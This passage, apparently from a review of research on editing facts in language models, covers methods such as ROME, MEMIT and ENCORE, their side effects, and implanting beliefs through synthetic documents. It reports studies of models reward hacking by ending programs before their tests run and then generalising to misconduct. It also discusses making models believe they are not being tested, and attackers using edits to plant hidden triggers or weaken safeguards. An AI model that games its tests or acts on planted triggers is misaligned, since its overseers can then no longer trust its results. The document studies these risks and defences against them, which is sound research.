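The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and those of R are the differences between the wanted and current values. C₀ is the average pattern of existing keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. The constant sets how strongly the update protects those keys. ROME requires the edited key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs. In the toy case with C₀ = I, one MEMIT update makes (1, 0) return (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway to the target. It makes (0.6, 0.8) return (0.3, 1.1), a smaller disturbance than ROME's.

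MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes what the model's internal state after layer 8 should be for each new fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after changing each layer, because every change alters the input to the layers above.

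After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of the rewordings. On questions about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer 73.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% before editing. When ROME made the same edits one at a time, all three scores were about 50%. Each score compares only two answers, so guessing would give 50%.

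### How could a single edit wreck a model?

ROME could fail long before 10,000 edits. According to *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), one ROME edit from CounterFact was enough to make each of three language models collapse. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, an EMNLP paper, found no reason for this in ROME's mathematics, but they did find one in its code. The program computed

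Δ = (v\* − Wkᵒ)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀkᵒ),

where kᵒ is the key from the bare prompt, with no random text before it. The published formula uses the averaged key k\* throughout. The mismatch does little harm when the two keys are similar, but when they are nearly at right angles the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes enormous.

In the toy case, suppose kᵒ is (0.01, −1) and everything else is as before. The denominator is now 0.01, and the edited matrix is [[0, 0], [200, 1]]. The matrix returns (0, 1) for the bare prompt's key, so the edit appears to have worked, but it returns (0, 120.8) for (0.6, 0.8).

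*The Fall of ROME: Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2024) measured the same thing in real models. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 69 to over 26,000.

Yang and colleagues also explained why only certain facts cause the fault. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token in these models cannot draw on any other token, and its internal representation differs sharply from those of later tokens. The averaged key always has text before the subject, so it differs greatly from the bare key. Llama 2's tokenizer inserts a special token before the text, which prevents this problem. Llama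 2 had only 21 harmful cases among CounterFact's 21,919 facts. All 21 had subjects ending in a full stop, but they did not establish why these edits were harmful.

Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the collapse, and GPT-2 XL's perplexity after previously harmful edits was at most 70.71. However, only 5.19% of those edits succeeded, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, edit success rose to 100%, though paraphrase generalization reached only 16.88%.

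The correction made a large difference over long sequences of edits. After 5,000 successive edits, GPT-J ranked the new answer higher on 62.4% of edited prompts with the original code and 97.9% with the corrected code. The share of answers preserved for similar subjects rose only from 52.1% to 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when the corrected code made each edit on a fresh model. Gupta and colleagues also found that the updates still grew and that performance on other tasks still declined, though gradually. The coding error therefore explains the sudden collapses, but not all of the degradation that Yao and colleagues saw by the hundredth edit.

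### Damage to general abilities

Locality tests cover other facts, but an edited model also has to summarise, reason and hold a conversation. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (EMNLP 2024), Gu, Xu and colleagues tested these wider abilities in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. They made edits from zsRE with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN, a method that alters individual neurons. They then gave the models eight tasks: mathematical reasoning, logical inference between sentences, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, finding names in text, and judging sentiment.

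A single KN edit reduced performance to nearly zero on all eight tasks, although it changed less than 1% of the weights. With ROME, scores fluctuated and gradually fell as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, they generally fell as the number of facts in a batch increased. Gu and colleagues first released these results two months before *Rebuilding ROME*, so the coding error may have contributed to ROME's losses, but it can't explain those of the other methods.

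They attributed the damage to changing the weights too much. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 52.2% of the entries had changed by more than that.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, RECT, ranks the entries of an update by relative change, |ΔW/W|, keeps the top 40% and sets the rest to zero. Models edited with RECT kept over 94% of their edit success and paraphrase generalization, and did better at summarisation and question answering than models edited without it. Keeping a random 40% worked less well, so the choice of entries matters. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues did not establish whether RECT would remain effective over more edits.

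### Ten thousand edits in sequence

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., Findings of EMNLP 2025) traced the slower decay to two causes. An earlier version, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), gives the measurements.

One cause is that the search for v\* goes on too long. Before editing, Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it had already learned. It assigned new facts an average of 77% after MEMIT edits and 99% after edits with EMMET, a batch version of ROME. The remedy is to stop the search once the new answer is the most probable one in every context used for the edit, which lowered MEMIT's average to 41%.

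The other cause is growth in the edited matrices. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to predict the next word. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the norm (overall size) of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold, and the five edited layers produced 85% of the summed size of all the outputs. These layers could override the rest of the network, which helps the edits succeed but outweighs information that other tasks need. To limit this growth, the researchers added a penalty on ‖Ŵ − W₀‖², the squared distance between the edited and original weights. The solution is still a single formula, which differs from MEMIT's only by a multiple of the identity matrix added inside the inverse.

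They made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100, and then scored all of them by comparing the new answer with the old. The results, in percent:

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 49.68 | 49.29 | 51.31 |
| MEMIT, early stopping | 65.78 | 57.58 | 50.25 |
| MEMIT, norm penalty | 85.72 | 77.08 | 58.45 |
| Both (ENCORE) | 88.77 | 78.19 | 60.07 |

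With both remedies, the published paper also reports 42–61% less editing time, and the model kept roughly its original performance on six general tasks, including a broad knowledge test and sentiment analysis. This is strong evidence that long sequences of edits need not destroy a model. But considerable damage can go undetected on general tasks. The last column shows that after ENCORE's edits, the model did not rate the original answer as more likely than the edit's new answer on about 40% of questions about similar subjects. The norm penalty also helped much less when added to EMMET or to AlphaEdit, a method that restricts updates to directions meant not to affect existing keys.

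### Failed edits and damaged neighbours

The obvious response to a failed edit is to repeat it, as De Cao and colleagues did with KnowledgeEditor. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) applied this to locate-then-edit methods in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, another Findings paper. They call a failed edit "UnderEdit" and damage to neighbouring facts "OverEdit". In their example, an edit changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda, but the model should still answer that Apple makes the iPhone 11.

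The iterative method repeats the whole edit until the updated weights predict the new answers almost as well as the ideal internal states would. The neighbour-assisted version also rewards keeping one neighbouring fact during the search for the new state. The paper reports reducing UnderEdit by up to 38 percentage points and OverEdit by up to 6. Both figures are gains in an overall score, the harmonic mean of edit success, paraphrase generalization and locality. The individual measures changed much more.

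The 38 points come from 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with PMET, a relative of MEMIT. Over ten rounds, edit success rose from 21.67% to 99.33%, while locality fell from 91.67% to 75.33%. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already succeeded on 99% of edits, repetition raised the overall score by just over a point. The 6 points come from adding a neighbour to MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, which raised locality from 52% to 86% and lowered paraphrase generalization from 38% to 36%. The neighbour in the edit and those in the test share the same correct answer (Apple, in the example), so this result may not hold for facts with other answers.

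Repetition can also be harmful. A second round of MEMIT on Llama 2 7B lowered edit success from 91.67% to 14.33% and raised perplexity from 42 to over 9,000. Adding a neighbour to PMET on the same model cut locality from 70% to 26%. Baghel and colleagues advise users to decide whether generalization or locality matters more for their application.

### What edited models write about people

A locality score counts every unwanted change equally, but some are worse than others. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, EMNLP 2024) introduces SeeSaw-CF, a dataset of 3,516 edits to facts about people's gender, field of work, native language, birthplace or citizenship. Its tests look for changes in the same property of other people, in other properties of the same person, and in free text about that person.

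The clearest effects were on other properties of the same person. Before an edit to a person's gender, GPT-J named their field of work correctly 24% of the time. After the edit, this fell to 17% with constrained fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. Editing birthplace with MEMIT lowered accuracy on field of work from 22% to 12%. Edits to birthplace or work almost never changed the model's answer about gender.

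The effects on other people were less regular. When MEND changed a random person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from African and Asian countries. The loss of confidence was smaller for people from North American countries. Fine-tuning, however, did the most harm to facts about North Americans and Europeans. Of five models edited with MEMIT, Mistral-instruct did worst, losing confidence in 33% of the combinations of racial group and property and in three of the eight combinations for gender (37.5%).

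Three annotators compared 252 pairs of passages that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. After one edit, the model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". A positive score means a flaw was more present after the edit. Sexism scored 0.509 after gender edits, and xenophobia 0.172 after citizenship edits, with smaller but statistically significant rises in racism, classism and religious content.

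Most of the gender edits changed a man to a woman, and most of the citizenship edits changed a European's citizenship to a country in Asia, Africa or the Middle East. The comparison therefore can't separate damage from the edit from prejudice the model already showed towards women or foreigners. Testing the unedited model on comparable women would help to distinguish the two. But the result is harmful either way for someone correcting a record, and Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women would need this kind of gender edit.

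### Do the usual tests measure locality?

Many tests since 2021 compare an edited model's answers with a reference answer from a dataset rather than with the model's answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that this hides much of what an edit changes. On zsRE's locality questions, unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answer only about 33% of the time, and even then it reproduced the exact wording in 0.5% of cases. CounterFact's two-answer comparison is instead too lenient, because a model can change its answer to almost anything and still pass.

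They varied the constant that protects existing keys in MEMIT from 1.5 million down to 150 to see whether the tests respond to real changes. CounterFact's comparison score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%. They proposed measuring how many of the model's most probable next tokens stay the same after an edit. For the single most probable token, agreement fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The KL divergence, which the 2021 editor used as its constraint, gave the same ordering.

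The new measure separates methods that look alike on the old one. These are results, in percent, for 2,000 CounterFact edits made in one batch on Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Edit success | Old comparison | Same top token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| RECT | 96.8 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 |
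| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT differ by half a point on the old test and by more than five points on the new one. RECT barely differs from plain MEMIT on either test, so its benefit to general tasks does not bring better locality here. WISE leaves nearly every top token unchanged, mainly because it makes few of the requested edits.

After MEMIT edits, the model's top token stayed the same for only 46.0% of zsRE questions. Some of the changes are probably stylistic, since an answer that begins with a name instead of "The" counts as changed. Exact matches with zsRE's short reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5.1% after editing, which suggests that the model answered more directly. The measure detects drift well, but it doesn't distinguish a lost fact from one that is stated differently.

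In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the numerical form of a prompt, rather than using fixed questions, and compare the internal states of the edited and unedited models on the result. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit succeeded in 99.6% of its CounterFact edits, but the similarity of the states was 67.70, where 100 means no change. MEMIT scored 65.26 and ROME 54.08. Noisy inputs may not correspond to any real sentence, so these scores don't measure the share of facts lost.

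Neither measure yet establishes how stable a long sequence of edits is. Liu and colleagues compared methods on a single batch because interactions between successive edits would have obscured what they were measuring. The only evidence for ENCORE's 10,000 edits is of the older kind, from general tasks and a two-answer comparison.

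## Can editing correct or control what a model believes?

Despite these side effects, editing could be useful. A company that finds a wrong answer in a deployed model would rather fix it than retrain the model and repeat all its tests. De Cao and colleagues therefore wanted an edit to leave every other prediction, and even its probability, the same. Editing might also remove private information from a model.

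A model may behave well only when it recognises a test, so safety researchers would also like to use editing to make it believe that it isn't being tested, then see what it does. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions another use, replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

Some of these uses require changing what a model believes, not just what it answers. Here, a model believes a fact if its answers are consistent with the fact and with one another, it uses the fact in reasoning, and it keeps to the fact when challenged. This definition is based on behaviour and does not depend on whether the model has convictions in the human sense.

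### One new fact doesn't settle the others

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing inherits the difficulties of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. An edited model must give some probability to "Obama is Canadian", but nobody can say which probability is right. The answer also depends on background beliefs, so two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Edits also usually come without a source, which a person would use to decide how much else to revise.

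Multi-hop benchmarks such as MQuAKE get around this by assuming that every unedited fact stays the same. That is reasonable when a country gets a new prime minister, but less so when an edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E. A model's answers might then reasonably describe a different James Watt from the eighteenth-century engineer, and the benchmark would mark them wrong.

Hase and colleagues also questioned whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model learns to imitate many authors, so it may represent what various people believe without having a single set of beliefs. Later training for truthfulness pushes it towards a single set, but nobody knows how far. Neither kind of training teaches a model to revise its beliefs, so there is little reason to expect that a few training steps on one sentence will make it revise them sensibly.

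To test editing against known right answers, they built an artificial world from Wikidata facts in which some properties depend on others. For example, a person's school affects their likely occupation. They trained a small transformer (83 million weights) on 204 million tokens of text about this world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model serves as an ideal reasoner, because it calculates how far a new fact should shift every related probability:

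p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school),

where the sum runs over the schools the person may have attended. Suppose 80% of school A's graduates are architects and 10% of school B's are. If someone has a 90% chance of having attended A and a 10% chance of B, the chance that they are an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. If an edit raises the chance of B to 95%, the chance of their being an architect should fall to 13.5%.

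The edits, made with a minimal form of LoRA fine-tuning, always produced the requested answer and hardly affected answers about other people. But when the ideal reasoner also changed its answer about the dependent property, the edited model matched it only 1% of the time.

The 1% may be due to the model as much as the editing method. The model had memorised over 90% of the facts, so it may never have learned to infer an occupation from a school. Its probabilities were also inconsistent before any edit. Hase and colleagues acknowledged that a larger model might do better.

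### Correcting real mistakes

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether an edited model gives the new answer when someone asks the edited question in the ordinary way. Their dataset, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. On Llama 2 7B, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the mistakes, even with only one edit in place at a time, whereas the usual tests give about 96%.

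Most of the gap comes from how the usual tests score answers. They use teacher forcing, which means they supply the correct beginning of the answer before scoring each further word. For example, when an edit is meant to teach a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, the tests supply "Horacio" even if the model would have started with another name, then give it credit for continuing with "Coppola". The tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any errors that follow.

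Yang and colleagues instead put task instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on QAEdit, in percent:

| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME (corrected code) | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 |
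| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 |

Harder questions explain little of the drop, because average edit success also fell on the older zsRE dataset, from 95.6% to 43.8%. Models edited with WISE and GRACE often gave the new answer but scored very low because they then continued with wrong information, which is still a failure for anyone using the model. GRACE, which stores edits as replacement internal states, also depends heavily on the exact prompt. Adding instructions before the question, with the scoring otherwise unchanged, cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

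When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to about 10%.

### Do edits rest on shortcuts?

Even a successful edit may only link a name to an answer, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negation. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model then completes both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on negated questions, on all four datasets. When they made the edit itself negative ("is not English"), the model still gave "English" as her language.

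This is expected from ROME's design. ROME changes a layer's output at the last token of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so that token's representation can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The layer therefore produces the same edited output in both cases, and the editing objective doesn't train the later layers to treat them differently.

However, negation is a fair test of editing only if the unedited model handles it well, since a model that already ignores "not" will probably still ignore it after editing. Liu and colleagues' second test is less open to this objection. They asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false, which they considered about as difficult as asking for the fact itself, and every method did much worse. Hase and colleagues had seen something similar in their artificial world, where a model could learn a new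 fact without accepting the statement that the fact "is true".

### Suppressed or overwritten?

If an edit is a shortcut, the old fact may still be in the model, as KELE's inventors proposed. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), published in the Findings of ACL, another large language-processing conference, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues looked for a mechanism common to many edits. They trained a single binary mask to switch off selected weights among those that ROME and MEMIT had edited. The mask reversed 80% of the edits it was trained on and over 70% of other edits by removing excessive attention in later layers. When they applied the mask during editing, edit success fell from 98% to 38%.

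Kholmovaia and colleagues concluded that edits suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it. The best evidence is that a mask could restore old answers even for edits it wasn't trained on. The mask might have stored the answers from its training, but it couldn't have stored the others, so the information needed to recover them must have survived elsewhere in the model. This matters for privacy because someone with access to the weights might recover a fact that an edit seemed to have deleted.

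Information can be recoverable from a model without influencing what it normally says or does, so recovering the old fact doesn't show that the model still believes it. The experiments also don't show that all editing works by suppressing the old fact, since they covered only two related methods and the mask failed on more than a fifth of edits. Kholmovaia and colleagues also say that suppression explains why edits don't carry over to related facts. It may be part of the reason, but even if the old fact were gone, a model could fail to use the new one because the edit is in the wrong layer, as the CaKE paper argued.

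### Training on documents that assume the fact

A more compute-intensive approach, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains the model on thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to violations of basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

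For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. For prompting, they chose the most effective of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They then measured the depth of belief in three ways:

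- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it? If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: does the model keep to the fact when told that it was trained on something false, when asked to find errors in a text that assumes the fact, or when another model argues against it over four turns?
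- Internal representation: do the model's internal states for the fact resemble those for true statements? The researchers measured this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those states.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. SDF did well on both generality and robustness, except with the most implausible facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Letting a Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to its SDF beliefs.

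On standard probes, prompted and SDF facts both looked mostly like true ones, so passing such a probe evidently doesn't guarantee a robust belief. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most SDF facts. It missed only the most plausible: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, though, because the probe may have picked up on the synthetic documents' wording, which included more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text.

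The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short statements linking a subject to an object. Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into many such statements, often with long, awkward subjects. Their results show that AlphaEdit can't implant a complex story, but they are weaker evidence of how deeply it implants a simple fact. SDF also costs far more per fact, about $80 for the documents alone with the model Slocum and colleagues mostly used.

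The variety of the documents seems to matter. Training on paraphrases of the same story worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much less well when the model had to apply it. CaKE's puzzles probably help for a similar reason, since they also make a model use a fact in several ways.

### Later tests of implanted beliefs

SDF is now used in practice, and Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes using it "quite a bit". But two later findings cast doubt on how well it controls beliefs.

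The first concerns what models learn from the documents. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports experiments in which Mayne and colleagues trained models on documents asserting six false claims. A Qwen model's average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4%. The models also tended to believe the claims when the documents carried explicit warnings that the claims were false. Negation had too little effect, as it did in Liu and colleagues' negated edits. A commenter on *Negation neglect*, a post about the finding, inferred that SDF works for surprising reasons and is less likely to keep working.

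The second concerns what happens when training continues. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. Telling the model in a prompt during training that such hacking is acceptable prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from SDF, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

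Llama 3.3 70B seemed to adopt a favourable view of reward hacking. It expressed this view, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without synthetic document finetuning, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

In another experiment, they used documents linking reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act should be judged by its results. The original model did not strongly associate the two. This time the belief carried over, and the model gave more consequentialist answers once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one.

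They tested only one model and one training environment, and a belief about whether hacking is acceptable is less specific than one about the temperature of an oven. Still, a model can pass most of Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests and then generalise from later training as if it held the opposite belief. Someone who wants to control a model's future behaviour can't rely on those tests alone.

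### Should new facts go in the context?

He, Song and Sun (2025) argue in *Knowledge Updating?* against changing a model's weights for small updates. New facts usually arrive as a few pieces of text, and nobody can collect every consequence of each fact to train on. A model can already reason from text in its prompt, so they keep the updates in an external store. Their method, Selective Contextual Reasoning, retrieves the stored texts closest to a question and asks the model whether they are relevant. It adds relevant texts to the prompt; otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge.

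One study compared Selective Contextual Reasoning with ten editing methods on three models, with the models generating their answers without teacher forcing. No editing method did well on edit success, paraphrase generalization, locality and portability together, and most got much worse as edits accumulated. Selective Contextual Reasoning had balanced results on all four measures without any training. However, it depends on retrieving the right text, which became harder for MeLLo as its memory grew.

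The main objection is that context doesn't remove what the weights hold. When Slocum and colleagues challenged prompted models, the models often returned to their original beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found a sign of this inside Qwen3 8B by translating its middle-layer states into words. When they put a false fact in the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the translations far more often than when the prompt contained no fact.

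They then trained the model to believe whatever a special prompt tag contained, using documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts in the tag without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. The internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared. But the model still held a fact less firmly when challenged than if SDF had implanted that particular fact, and early attempts to use the method in safety tests showed no clear advantage over an ordinary prompt.

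How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. Developers can put a new prime minister's name in a customer-service system's prompt. A prompt isn't enough to protect a private address, because anyone who can run the model without the added text may still be able to extract the address. But on Kholmovaia and colleagues' evidence, the address may also be recoverable after editing with ROME or MEMIT.

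### Misuse, detection and reversal

A method that corrects a model can also corrupt it, as De Cao and colleagues warned in 2021. The risk is greatest when people download a model from an untrusted source, because an edited model can look normal on everything except the edited facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 position paper, *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, among work showing that attackers could use edits that need few resources to spread misinformation, introduce bias, weaken safeguards or plant hidden triggers.

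Researchers have made some progress in defending against harmful edits. According to Jiang and colleagues, existing methods can detect from the edited model alone whether a given fact has been edited. Other researchers have reversed edits by splitting the edited matrix into simple components and deleting the largest ones, which hold most of the edited information. But this also removes useful corrections.

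Jiang and colleagues' method instead learns which entries within those components to shrink to reverse only the chosen edits. In one test with ROME on GPT-2 XL, the model kept its answers for 74% of the edits that were supposed to stay, compared with 21% after deleting the largest components outright and 85% with a baseline that edited the model again. The method requires someone to have already identified the harmful edits, and the evidence that edits can be separated this way covers only moderate numbers of them.
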